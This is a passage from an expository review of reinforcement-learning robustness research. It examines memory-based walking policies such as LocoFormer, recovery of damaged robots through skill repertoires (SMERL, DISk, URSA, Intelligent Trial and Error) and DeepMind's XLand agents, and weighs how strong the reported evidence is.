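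*Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) trained policies for a walking robot with and without memory, and with and without varied physics, using ten seeds for each of the four combinations. Varied physics helped both kinds of policy, and policies with both memory and variation did best. Without variation, the policies with memory earned much more reward in training than the memoryless ones but did no better outside the training simulator, which the study attributes to overfitting to the simulator's physics.

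The one apparent exception is *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023), in which memory gave a humanoid robot no added benefit even when the physics varied. The paper attributes this to the narrow range of variation, which is plausible, since a policy gains little by identifying the physics if one way of walking works across the whole range. Memory and variety plausibly depend on each other in this way, so there may be no single answer to how much of the robustness comes from each.

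### LocoFormer

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) extended the approach from a robot hand with a broken joint to robots whose whole body is unknown to the policy. The policy controls robots with two or four legs, with or without wheels. The robotics company Skild AI trained it in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with large variations in inertia, motor control and joint limits.

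LocoFormer's memory is a Transformer, the type of network used in language models, with direct access to earlier observations. A version with six layers can use up to 18 seconds of experience, including experience from before a fall. In training, the robot could make several attempts within a time limit before a final one, and the training objective was the sum of the rewards from all of them. A fall could therefore lead to higher rewards in later attempts if it provided information about the robot's body. This adaptation is emergent in the same limited sense as the hand's.

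Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots it had not been trained on, with 1,000 environments for each. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure progress towards a goal. TRON1 is a two-legged robot without ankle joints, and Spot is a four-legged robot.

| Policy | Average of ten robots | TRON1 | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, zero-shot | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
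| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Short memory, with a description of the body | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| GRU, an older type of recurrent network | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Specialist trained on the robot itself | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The GRU also had memory and received the same training, so memory is not enough unless the network can learn to use it. The policy with short memory could look back over only 64 steps, a little more than a second, but received an accurate description of each body. It nearly matched LocoFormer on several ordinary robots but fell far behind on some of the unusual ones. Long memory may be most useful on those bodies, or the short-memory policy may have misinterpreted descriptions unlike any in its training. The comparison did not include a policy without memory, so it cannot show how much the varied training achieves alone.

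When the researchers locked a knee of a real four-legged Go2 robot as it walked, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again after 2 to 3 seconds. Training had not included three-legged robots, although it had included varied joint limits, which are somewhat similar. After the researchers cut off the robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot for 7 or 8 seconds before it began to move forwards with large swings of the thigh. (A caption in the same paper gives the time as tens of seconds.) When they made it stand on its hind legs, it fell at first but walked steadily on the third attempt.

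Liu and colleagues don't say how many times they tried each of these cases or how often it failed. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), a post on the company's website, presents the same demonstrations as evidence of a controller that adapts to "extreme morphological changes". It adds that a robot missing its lower legs flipped over when run by a controller trained for one robot, but it gives no success rates either. The post adds little support because it is a company's account of its own product. The demonstrations show that such recoveries can happen, and the simulated tests are much better evidence of how reliably the policy controls intact but unfamiliar bodies.

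### Independent work on unfamiliar and damaged bodies

Other groups have confirmed that one policy can control robots it has never seen, although most give the policy a description of the robot's body. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, trained a policy on 50 robots and up to 10 million variations of them, and it then worked on unseen real humanoids and quadrupeds. The policy in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) was trained on 817 simulated bodies and used the design files of two unseen real robots to make them walk. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) combines such a file with a recurrent memory. These policies generalise from varied training and do not need to infer anything about the body during the trial unless the description is wrong.

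A description of a robot's body becomes wrong when a leg breaks. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) therefore added a separate network that estimates the body's joint limits and mass from the last 0.4 seconds of movement. The network passes these estimates to a walking policy that was trained with the true values. A real Go2 robot using this system kept walking with one leg fully locked and with a 5-kilogram load, while policies without the estimates failed.

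Li and colleagues also tested the same walking policy with a fixed description of a normal Go2. This comes close to separating the effect of adaptation from that of varied training, because the weights and training were identical and only the adjustment was missing. The comparison is slightly unfair to the fixed version, since a false description may be worse than none. The skill is not emergent, because the estimating network was trained on the correct answers. In simulation, the system with this network clearly outperformed a policy that had to learn the connection between past movements and actions by itself. Both the locked joint and the load were within the training ranges, so for changes that engineers can foresee, teaching identification directly may work better than waiting for it to emerge.

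Robots have more trouble with faults they did not train on. In *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), four kinds of network that learned to walk with healthy motors only stayed upright in just 57% to 70% of runs with degraded motors. The same kinds of network trained with degraded motors all stayed upright on healthy ones. Many engineers therefore train robots on the faults themselves. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) does this with motors that lose power, and *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) does it with failed legs. Practice with a few faults may prepare a robot for others of the same type. The six-legged robot in *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025) trained with one of three joints disabled, then adjusted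 the timing of its legs when other joints failed.

Transfer to new bodies also varies widely with the task. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) trained a policy for small humanoids to stand up after a fall, leaving out one of seven robots each time. When tested on the robot left out, the policy succeeded in 72% of attempts for one robot, but in only 17% to 42% for each of the other six.

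When a change is large enough, a robot may need further training. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a legged robot whose policy was trained with ordinary randomisation. The robot failed all five trials carrying an extra 15 kilograms and all five on an oiled surface. For each condition, the researchers collected about 30 minutes of real movement, used it to correct a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and trained the policy further inside that model. The robot then succeeded in 80% of trials with the load and all trials on the oil. Further training is much slower than updating a recurrent state, but it can change the policy's weights when nothing the policy has learned fits the new conditions.

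## Walking robots: varied terrain, many gaits and recovery from damage

Researchers can also prepare robots for change by training them on rough terrain, or by giving them many different gaits so they can switch when one stops working. Varied terrain has given simulated walkers new skills and probably made them somewhat more robust. The evidence that having many gaits helps is stronger, because researchers have produced them without varying the environment. In those experiments, however, the designers usually made variety an explicit goal.

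### Jumping and crouching without a reward for either

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* used three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker that could move only forwards, backwards, up and down, a four-legged body, and a humanoid. Every episode had a new course, with obstacles such as hurdles, gaps, hills, walls and platforms. The policy received the heights of the ground ahead as well as the state of its own joints. The reward was mostly for moving forwards. For the four-legged body it was

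$$r = v_x + 0.05\,n_z - 0.01\,\lVert u \rVert^2$$

where $v_x$ is the speed along the track, $n_z$ runs from 1 when the torso is upright to −1 when it is upside down, and $u$ is the list of motor commands. (The main text also mentions a penalty for straying from the centre of the track.)

The reward has no term for jumping, crouching or turning, but the two-legged walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The four-legged body learned to turn left or right around walls, and to distinguish obstacles it could climb from those it had to walk around. Both bodies learned these skills with little variation between random seeds. The humanoid's results varied much more, and some seeds produced different gaits that performed about equally well.

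These skills are emergent in the same limited sense as fetching the key in the grid world, since the body has to jump to cross a gap. Some courses also used a curriculum in which the hurdles grew taller along the track. A walker trained on those courses improved faster than one that met tall and short hurdles in random order, but the curriculum did not specify how to get over a hurdle.

### Testing the walkers on unfamiliar ground

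The paper also argues that varied terrain should make a gait more robust. On flat ground, a peculiar gait may earn almost as much reward as a sturdy one, so training can produce either. On varied terrain, the peculiar gait fails more often, so the difference in reward is larger and training is more likely to produce the sturdy one.

To test this, the researchers trained some policies for two-legged and four-legged walkers on flat ground and others on hurdles. They then changed the friction of the ground, added rubble, altered the strength of the motors or tilted the ground, without including these changes in the policies' observations. The paper charts the normalised returns and describes a trend in favour of hurdle training, with "a notable advantage in some cases". It does not state the size of the advantage, and the researchers tested representative policies rather than averaging over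 many seeds.

The result is modest evidence that training on varied terrain helps, but it provides little evidence about whether learning to jump does. A walker does not need to jump to cope with a slope or a slippery floor. Training on hurdles probably also taught the policies to lift their feet and recover from stumbles, which would help on most kinds of difficult ground. A better test of the effect of learning to jump would compare two groups of walkers, one trained on hurdles of varied heights that they had to jump and the other on equally varied obstacles that they could step over.

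The researchers tested the humanoid less formally. They built two courses with unfamiliar terrain, see-saws and random shoves to the torso, and judged by watching it that its robustness was moderately large. They do not claim that varying the environment is sufficient.

### Rewarding different solutions to one task

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) kept the environment the same and varied the agent's behaviour. It gives the example of a person who has walked through a forest many times and remembers several paths. If a tree falls across the shortest one, the person can take another, but an agent that has learned only the shortest path is stuck.

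Their algorithm, Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning (SMERL), trains one network to perform several skills. At the start of each episode, it draws a skill number $z$ at random, gives it to the policy and keeps it fixed until the end. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the skill from the states the agent visits. The diversity bonus for visiting state $s$ is

$$\tilde r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

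where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. With five equally likely skills, $p(z)$ is 0.2. If the discriminator is 90% sure of the correct skill, the bonus is log 0.9 − log 0.2, or about 1.5. If it can only guess, the bonus is zero. Each skill therefore earns more by going where the others do not.

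The DIAYN algorithm uses this kind of bonus without any reward for the task, so its skills may be easy to tell apart but useless. SMERL adds the bonus to the task reward only when the skill already performs well:

$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}\!\left[R(\pi_z) \ge R^{*} - \varepsilon\right]\tilde r$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $R(\pi_z)$ is the return of skill $z$, and $R^{*}$ is the best possible return. The bracketed condition equals 1 if the skill's return is within $\varepsilon$ of $R^{*}$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Kumar and colleagues estimated $R^{*}$ by first training an ordinary agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm that SMERL builds on. In their main experiments, a skill received the bonus only if its return was within about 10% of that agent's.

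### Which changes the theory covers

Kumar and colleagues define the set of changed environments in which they expect such a repertoire to work. Let $M$ be the training environment, $M'$ the changed one, and $\pi^{*}_{M}$ and $\pi^{*}_{M'}$ the best policies for each. $M'$ belongs to the robustness set if

1. $R_M(\pi^{*}_{M}) - R_M(\pi^{*}_{M'}) \le \varepsilon$, so the best policy for the changed environment would also have been nearly optimal in the original one, and
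2. $\pi^{*}_{M'}$ produces the same trajectories in both environments.

To illustrate these conditions, suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 20 for reaching a hut within 20 steps. It knows three routes, and then a rockfall closes the mountain pass.

| Route | Steps | Return before the rockfall | Return after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| River | 12 | 8 | 8 |
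| Ridge | 18 | 2 | 2 |

An agent trained only to maximise its return takes the pass, and after the rockfall it stands in front of the rocks until time runs out. With $\varepsilon = 2$, SMERL gives the diversity bonus for both the pass and the river, so the agent has a reason to learn both. After the rockfall it tries each skill once, scores −20 on the pass and 8 on the river, and takes the river from then on. The rockfall meets both conditions, because the river route was only 2 points worse than the pass and the rocks did not affect it.

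If a flood also closed the river, the ridge would become the best route. It was 8 points worse than the pass in training, so this change is outside the set, and the agent would probably not have kept the ridge as a skill. A larger $\varepsilon$ would let it keep the ridge, but would also allow worse skills in general.

The set does not cover a new shortcut either. Suppose a five-step tunnel opens where there was solid rock. In the original environment, a policy that heads for the tunnel would have walked into the rock, so that policy fails both conditions. The agent can still take the pass and do as well as before, but it has no skill that uses the tunnel. In NovGrid's terms, the theory covers some barriers but not shortcuts like this one.

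Kumar and colleagues prove that, within the set, their objective yields the best possible collection of policies, but the proof requires at least as many skills as there are nearly optimal policies. That number can be enormous. If a grid has 20 squares that the agent never visits and four possible actions in each, about a trillion policies take exactly the same route. One skill per distinct route would probably be enough in practice. The proof also assumes discrete states and actions, while the main experiments used continuous movements and only five skills. The theory helps explain when the method should work, but it does not guarantee the experimental results.

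### How well the repertoire worked

The main tests used three simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Walker and Hopper, each trained in a single environment. The researchers then put an obstacle in the agent's way, pushed one of its joints for a few time steps, or disabled some of its motors for up to 100 steps. The agent tried each of its five skills for one episode, and the researchers took the highest-scoring skill and averaged its scores over five more runs.

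They compared SMERL with several alternatives, using three seeds for each:

| Method | What it learns | Result compared with SMERL |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, one policy | One solution | Never more robust |
| SAC, five policies | Five solutions, no diversity bonus | Never more robust |
| DIAYN | Five distinct skills, no task reward | Only occasionally solved the task |
| SAC + DIAYN | Five skills, bonus always added | Worse or similar, except on Walker with failed motors and to some degree with obstacles |
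| RARL | One policy, trained against a simulated adversary that pushes it | Less consistently robust |

The comparison with five SAC policies is the most informative because both agents trained in one environment, had five skills and got the same number of trials after the change, but only SMERL had the diversity bonus. SMERL's advantage therefore cannot come from a more varied training environment. The comparison is still imperfect, because SMERL needed an extra training run to estimate the best return, and the researchers tuned its settings on one of the obstacle tests.

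RARL's results show the limits of training for particular changes. Its adversary pushed the body during training, and the resulting policy resisted pushes and motor failures better than a single SAC policy did, but it handled obstacles worse, even though it had trained for five times as many steps as the SAC policy.

The table shows how much the choice of skill can matter. It gives the scores of Hopper's five skills, from one seed, as the push to a joint gets stronger.

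| Skill | No push | Force 50 | Force 70 | Force 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 663.9 | 667.5 | 376.3 | 191.0 |
| 2 | 658.0 | 617.6 | 585.0 | 547.1 |
| 3 | 612.6 | 602.4 | 617.9 | 632.8 |
| 4 | 630.0 | 622.6 | 612.4 | 605.4 |
| 5 | 630.8 | 632.1 | 630.0 | 635.2 |

Skill 1 scores highest in the original environment but loses about 473 points under the strongest push, while an agent that switches to skill 5 loses only about 29. Nobody could have known from skill 5's training score, which was the third highest, that the skill was robust.

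Having several skills helps only when the usual one fails and another still works, which was not always the case. Walker's best skill in training was still its best when pushed with a force of 50, and at a force of 90 none of its skills scored more than 122, compared with up to 894 without a push. With HalfCheetah, the same skill was best at every obstacle height tested.

*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found that the best way to encourage variety depends on how much a robot's motors change. It compared SMERL with a method that always adds the diversity bonus to the task reward, using a simulated four-legged "ant". SMERL did better by more than 20% of the maximum score when the change to the motors was below 25%. When the change exceeded 60%, the other method did as well or better. Skills that are mediocre under normal conditions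 may be worth keeping for extreme changes.

*Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation* (2022) also found that training several policies worked significantly better than training one when the dynamics changed. Its comparison of diversity methods was less conclusive. On a simulated four-legged robot with a failed motor, SMERL scored 2.7 and the paper's own method 3.1, but each score had a reported spread of more than 1.

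### Discovering skills without a task

SMERL learns different solutions to a given task, whereas unsupervised skill discovery trains the agent without a task reward to build a repertoire of skills for later use. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) describes the typical approach as maximising the mutual information between a skill and some aspect of the behaviour it produces. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and SMERL's discriminator is a way of estimating it.

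A skill that differs from the others may still be too erratic to use. *DADS* (Sharma, 2020), a post on Google's research blog, presents a method that rewards skills for being predictable as well as different. It trains a network to predict how the state will change under each skill, and the reward is high when skills cause different changes that the network can predict. The agent can chain these predictions to simulate several sequences of skills and choose the best one for a new task without further training. A later version, off-DADS, produced a variety of gaits on a real four-legged robot, starting from random weights and using no task reward.

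Damage would probably make such predictions less accurate, because they describe an intact body. The agent would have to correct them before it could rely on its plans again.

If the body or the world changes during training, there is also a danger that new skills will overwrite old ones. Shafiullah and Pinto (2022), in *One After Another*, deal with this by training skills in sequence, each in its own network, and freezing each one when it is finished. Their method, DISk, gives a new skill the reward

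$$r = \beta d_{\text{others}} - \alpha d_{\text{self}}$$

where $d_{\text{others}}$ is the distance from the current state to similar states visited by earlier skills, and $d_{\text{self}}$ is the distance to similar states that the new skill itself has recently visited. The skill therefore learns to behave consistently but differently from its predecessors. The distances compare velocities, a measure that the researchers chose, so they had some influence over what counted as different.

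In one test of DISk, a simulated ant had a different leg disabled every million training steps. Off-DADS did best with whichever leg had been broken most recently and lost skills it had learned earlier. Each DISk skill kept working with the broken leg it had trained with. This is good evidence that freezing skills preserves them, but not that they help with unexpected damage, because every leg broken in the test had also been broken in training. Using a separate network for each skill also has a drawback. On the easier HalfCheetah body, DISk produced less varied skills than DIAYN and off-DADS, which share what they learn across skills.

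### Finding a gait after damage

With five skills, an agent can try them all. With hundreds, a damaged robot needs a way to find a good one in a few attempts. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) introduced Intelligent Trial and Error, which begins with a map of many behaviours and how well each should perform on an intact robot. After damage, the robot searches the map as follows:

1. Choose the behaviour with the best combination of high predicted performance and high uncertainty.
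2. Try it and measure how well it works.
3. Update the prediction for that behaviour and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones.
4. Repeat until a behaviour is good enough or the trials run out.

A common rule for step 1 is to choose the behaviour $z$ that maximises $\mu(z) + \kappa\sigma(z)$, where $\mu(z)$ is the predicted performance of $z$, $\sigma(z)$ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and $\kappa$ is the weight given to uncertainty. If a gait that relies on the front left leg fails, the update also lowers the predictions for similar gaits, so the robot can skip most of them. When the researchers ran the same kind of search without the map, directly on the controller's parameters, it found no working controllers.

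The robot does not need to know which part is broken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) contrasts this approach with methods that diagnose the damage first. The search relies on the assumption that behaviours that do not use the damaged part should work much as they did before, which *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) calls the transferability hypothesis. This assumption resembles the second condition of SMERL's robustness set. The 2016 paper reports that Intelligent Trial and Error enabled a six-legged robot and a robot arm to compensate for many kinds of damage in less than two minutes.

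### A repertoire learned on a real robot

The maps in those experiments came from simulations. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) used their method, URSA, to build a repertoire directly on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, from five hours of movement.

URSA describes a skill by the average of certain features of the robot's movement. For example, if the features were whether each of the four feet is touching the ground, a skill of (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) could mean that the left feet touch the ground 80% of the time and the right feet 30%, which might be a limp. In the main experiment, a network called a variational autoencoder learned the features by compressing the joint angles and body height into two numbers.

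As the robot moves, URSA adds the features of safe states to a repertoire of 4,096 points. When the repertoire is full, it removes whichever point is closest to its neighbour, so the remaining points spread out. It then draws a target skill $z$ from around these points and trains the policy to solve

$$\max_{\pi_z} V(s,z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \bar\phi_z - z \rVert \le \delta, \quad C(s,z) \le 0$$

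where $V$ is the expected return, $\bar\phi_z$ the average features that the policy produces, $\delta$ the permitted distance from the target, and $C$ the expected cost of unsafe states. For forward walking, the return mostly rewards speed and the cost penalises a body that is not upright. A learned model of the robot's dynamics lets the policy do much of its practice in imagined movements, so five hours of real data go further.

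After the robot is damaged, URSA uses a version of Intelligent Trial and Error with eight trials. The initial map comes from the returns predicted for 512 skills. Grillotti and colleagues compared URSA with DayDreamer, which learns a single gait using the same kind of model, and with DOMiNiC, which learns eight different skills but requires each to achieve at least 90% of the optimal value.

Grillotti and colleagues report that URSA outperformed all baselines in 5 of 9 simulated damage scenarios and 3 of 5 real ones. The simulated results come from five runs per scenario and the real ones from only two, so the real results could easily change with more runs. Before any damage, the real robot scored higher with URSA than with DayDreamer, so part of URSA's lead after damage may come from a better starting point. However, they also report a smaller overall loss of performance with URSA.

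For the simulated robot, they tested both the best skill in the repertoire, found by trying every skill, and the skill found by the eight-trial search. Only the search result shows what the robot could achieve within its eight trials, and the headline count of five wins is reported without specifying which measure it uses. The search did beat both baselines when joints in the upper leg failed.

Trying every skill would be impractical on a real robot. In training, each skill ran for 250 steps at 20 steps per second, or 12.5 seconds. If each trial after damage took that long, eight trials would take 100 seconds and all 512 skills would take nearly two hours.

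When a whole leg failed, DOMiNiC did better than URSA, even though its eight skills were much less varied. Grillotti and colleagues conclude that DOMiNiC's requirement for near-optimal skills was more useful under severe damage. They also point out that URSA's skills share one network, so some gaits depend on the same legs and fail together. Another possible reason is that URSA's repertoire includes skills that hardly move the robot, whereas DOMiNiC can try all of its good skills in eight trials.

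This seems to conflict with the neuroevolution study, where the looser method caught up with SMERL under extreme changes, but the two studies used different robots, kinds of damage and ways of choosing a skill. Together they suggest that recovery depends on whether the repertoire contains a gait that avoids the damaged part and whether the robot can find it in time, and that the severity of damage alone does not determine how far the repertoire should depart from optimal skills.

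The choice of features also affects which faults a repertoire can cover. Grillotti and colleagues expect that leaving the rear joints out of the features would produce less varied rear-leg movement and worse recovery when a rear leg fails. Engineers therefore still have to decide which parts of the body should vary in their movement, even if they don't design the gaits by hand.

### Whether these skills are emergent

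The individual gaits count as emergent, and so does the way a simulated arm balanced cubes on their edges and corners when Groth and colleagues trained it with a curiosity bonus. The variety of gaits does not, because SMERL, DADS and DISk reward variety directly. URSA has no separate diversity reward, but variety is still built into its training, because it spreads out its targets and trains the policy to match them. Recovery by searching for a new gait is not emergent either, because engineers wrote the search. The robots that adapted through memory, however, learned during training how to respond to a fault.

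The experiments are therefore better evidence that a varied repertoire helps than that emergent skills help. The five SAC policies trained without a diversity bonus come closer to testing unrewarded variety, and they outperformed a single SAC policy in every kind of test except HalfCheetah with an obstacle. This suggests that accidental differences between policies can be useful, though some of the gain may come from having five attempts instead of one. In a simple navigation task, nearly all of SAC's policies took the same straight path, so SAC does not reliably produce such differences.

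In the 2017 study, different seeds sometimes produced different humanoid gaits, so the policies could have formed another repertoire of this kind. Nobody reports keeping several of these policies and choosing among them after a change.

### What a damaged robot has to detect and try

A robot can search a repertoire without diagnosing what went wrong, but it must decide when to start. In the SMERL and URSA experiments, the researchers introduced the damage and then began the trials. A robot working by itself would have to detect a drop in performance and decide whether the cause was lasting. If it slowed down on a short slope, for example, it might waste time testing new gaits when the old one would soon work again.

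The robot must also measure the result of each trial. A simulator provides the return automatically, but a real robot has to estimate its own speed and posture, perhaps with damaged sensors. A wrong measurement could lead it to reject a good gait or keep a bad one, and with only eight trials it has few chances to correct the mistake.

SMERL's procedure assumes that the agent can run every skill for a full episode and start again. This is harmless in simulation, but a real robot trying skills on a staircase could have a bad fall. URSA's safety constraint reduces the risk during training by penalising skills that fail to keep the robot upright. But it learns which skills are safe on an undamaged robot, and a safe gait may become unsafe after a leg fails. The robot would need to update its predictions of safety as well as speed, or start with slow, stable gaits even if faster ones look more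 promising.

Having to return the robot to a starting point between trials is another difficulty. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* was an early attempt to remove this need, and *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) shows that researchers continue to work on it. With URSA, a person still had to bring the robot back whenever it left the training area.

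## XLand agents trained on a very large set of tasks

The SMERL agents trained in a single environment and learned several ways to behave in it, whereas DeepMind's XLand trains one agent on so many tasks that it can attempt a new one without further training. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) reports that the final agent earned at least some reward on 95% of held-out tasks. It also did things that nobody had rewarded, such as rearranging objects until it reached its goal. These behaviours may explain why it generalises, but the experiments leave this mostly open.

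### Worlds, games and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of other players. A generator builds the world by placing floor tiles and ramps on a grid, under constraints that keep the playable areas connected. It then adds two or three players and movable objects, which come in three colours and four shapes. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for 5 seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for 3 seconds. A 9 by 9 grid allows more than 10^16 landscapes before the generator adds any objects.

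The game gives each player a goal made of simple relations, such as "I am holding a yellow sphere" or "the black pyramid is on the orange floor". A goal can have several options, each of which is a list of relations that must all hold at once. The reward at each step is

$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s)$$

where $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if relation $j$ of option $i$ holds in state $s$ and 0 if it does not. The player therefore gets 1 point for every step at which at least one option is fully satisfied, up to 900 points in a two-minute episode. With about 200 relations to choose from, there are more than 10^37 different two-player games. The final agent had trained on about 700,000.

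The co-players are mostly trained agents with their own goals, but one stands still and another acts at random. The learning agent receives first-person images and a description of its own goal, but not the other players' goals or its own reward. Layouts, lighting, co-players and goals vary from task to task, while the controls, gadgets and basic physics stay the same.

### Choosing the training tasks

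Many randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. Before using a task, the training system therefore runs the agent on it for ten episodes, and does the same with a control player that acts at random. It accepts the task if

1. the agent rarely gets a high score,
2. the agent usually does better than the control player, and
3. the control player does badly on average.

For example, one set of thresholds would reject any task in which the agent scored more than 450 in a single episode, or failed to beat the control player by 2 points in every episode. Several agents train in parallel with different thresholds. When one agent clearly outperforms another, the system replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly alters the copy's thresholds.

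The researchers trained five generations of agents in this way. Each new generation began by learning to match the best agent of the previous one, which also joined the pool of co-players. In the first two generations, the researchers wanted agents to earn some reward on as many tasks as possible, so they encouraged them to interact with objects by rewarding them for achieving a goal, then undoing it, then achieving it again. From the third generation on, they used the ordinary reward and selected agents for high scores across the full range of tasks. Later agents trained against stronger opponents, in more competitive games and on goals with fewer options, although the researchers had not planned this progression.

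In a shorter experiment, removing the selection of training tasks lowered the agents' score on their weaker games by about 65%, although the generator could still produce the same huge variety of tasks. A large set of tasks is therefore not enough if the agent spends most of its time on tasks that teach it little.

### Scores on held-out tasks

The test set combines 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks that the agents never trained on. Because nobody knows the best possible score in most games, Stooke and colleagues compare the agent with a set of reference agents:

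$$\text{normalised score}(\pi, g) = \frac{\text{perf}(\pi, g)}{\max_{\pi'} \text{perf}(\pi', g)}$$

Here perf is the average return over many worlds against the most difficult co-players, and $\pi'$ can be any mixture of the reference agents. The researchers then rank the agent's scores from worst to best. A 10th-percentile score of 82%, for instance, means the agent reached at least 82% of the reference performance in nine games out of ten. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every percentile up to the median and higher at one or more of them, so an agent cannot make up for many failures by excelling at a few games.

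| Measure on the test set | Best agent after two generations | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th-percentile score | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

A single rewarded step out of 900 is enough for a task to count towards the first row, so the headline figure of 95% is a very lenient measure. It rose by only 4 percentage points in the last three generations, while the score on weaker games more than tripled. (The median can exceed 100% because the reference agents came from earlier stages of the project and were far from perfect.)

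The researchers attribute all the remaining failures to tasks that even a human could not solve. Most of these require the agent to put another player on a particular floor or make it hold an object, and one is impossible because of a physics bug. But the agent also failed a game the researchers wrote in which the co-player follows the agent around, so the agent could have led it to the right floor. Apparently, the agent had not learned to influence other players through its own movements, and the impossible tasks had hidden this weakness.

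### Hand-written games and a change of goal

The follower game was one of 42 that the researchers wrote by hand, along with capture the flag, king of the hill and hide-and-seek. Many of these games were outside the range of training or very rare within it. The final agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900. When hiding in hide-and-seek, the agent ran up a ramp and kept to the far side of a platform, and when seeking, it stayed close behind its opponent. It had never played hide-and-seek, but some of its training games had rewarded it for seeing another player.

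The agent failed at games in which it needed several ramps to climb several floors. It also failed when a chasm separated it from its target, because it walked into the chasm and could not get out. No training world had contained a place the agent could not leave, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that it had come to assume it could never get trapped.

The researchers fine-tuned the agent on a selection of the hand-written games for 100 million steps each, which took about half an hour. Average scores, as a share of 900 points, were 9% for an agent trained from scratch for the same time, 39% for the XLand agent before fine-tuning and 77% after it. The reported average improvement of 340% is much larger than the rise from 39% to 77%, probably because some games started from a very low score. The fine-tuned agent also learned to lead its follower to the right floor. Pretraining on XLand was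 much more useful for new tasks than pretraining on hide-and-seek alone had been for OpenAI's agents.

In one experiment on 500 simple tasks, the researchers gave the agent a new goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent scored almost as well as when they also wiped its memory at that moment, so remembering the old goal did little to hold it back. This directly tests robustness to a changed reward with the weights frozen, but the change was mild. The agent received a description of the new goal, each goal was a single relation, and the co-player stood still. The first two generations of agents had also been rewarded for reversing what they had just done, which may have helped.

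### Which behaviours are emergent

Stooke and colleagues describe several behaviours as emergent, which they identified in different ways. They found tool use and experimentation by watching the agent. In one episode, the target was on a raised floor with no ramp, a layout the world generator never produces. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed partly on the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. In another, the agent had to put a purple cube near both a yellow cube and a black cube while keeping the yellow and black cubes apart. It rearranged the cubes for about 50 seconds until it happened upon the right order, then stopped. These are selected episodes, and the researchers acknowledge that throwing objects may just be a habit of stirring things up when the agent does not know what to do.

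The agent stopped moving the cubes even though it does not receive its reward as an input, so it must have recognised success from the images. To check this, the researchers recorded the network's internal activity over 30,000 episodes and fitted a two-dimensional map to it, in which similar states lie close together. They then tried to predict certain facts about the game from the position on the map, and could tell whether the agent was currently earning reward with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

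The agent's ability to recognise success is not fully emergent, because an extra loss trained the network to predict which of the relations in its goal currently held. The designers never required the agent to stop when it had succeeded, but they did train it on most of the information it needed to do so. Its ability to switch between options is not fully emergent either, because the network has a module that estimates the value of each option separately and is built to favour the most promising one.

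To measure social behaviour, the researchers took 13 snapshots of the final agent from different points in training and played every pair against each other in 1,000 worlds. In one game, the agent could use either of two spheres, but its opponent's goal required one of them. Later snapshots chose the uncontested sphere more often, although this did not necessarily earn them more reward. In a version of the game of chicken, later snapshots also cooperated more with copies of themselves. These results are better evidence than the selected episodes because they show how often each behaviour occurred and how that changed with training.

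### Do these behaviours cause the generalisation?

In the puzzle with three cubes, the agent reached its goal by experimenting, so "it generalised to the puzzle" and "it experimented successfully" describe the same episode. Asking whether experimenting causes generalisation is useful only for the test set as a whole, where it means asking how much reward the agent would lose if it could not experiment. It might lose very little, because many tasks only require finding an object and picking it up.

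The answer probably differs between behaviours. Recognising success seems to be part of generalisation, because an agent that never sees its reward would struggle with unfamiliar goals if it couldn't tell when it had achieved them. Avoiding conflict looks more like a by-product, at least in the game where it was measured, since it did not reliably increase the score. Experimentation is the most likely to be a cause, but probably only on tasks where the agent cannot see what to do at the start.

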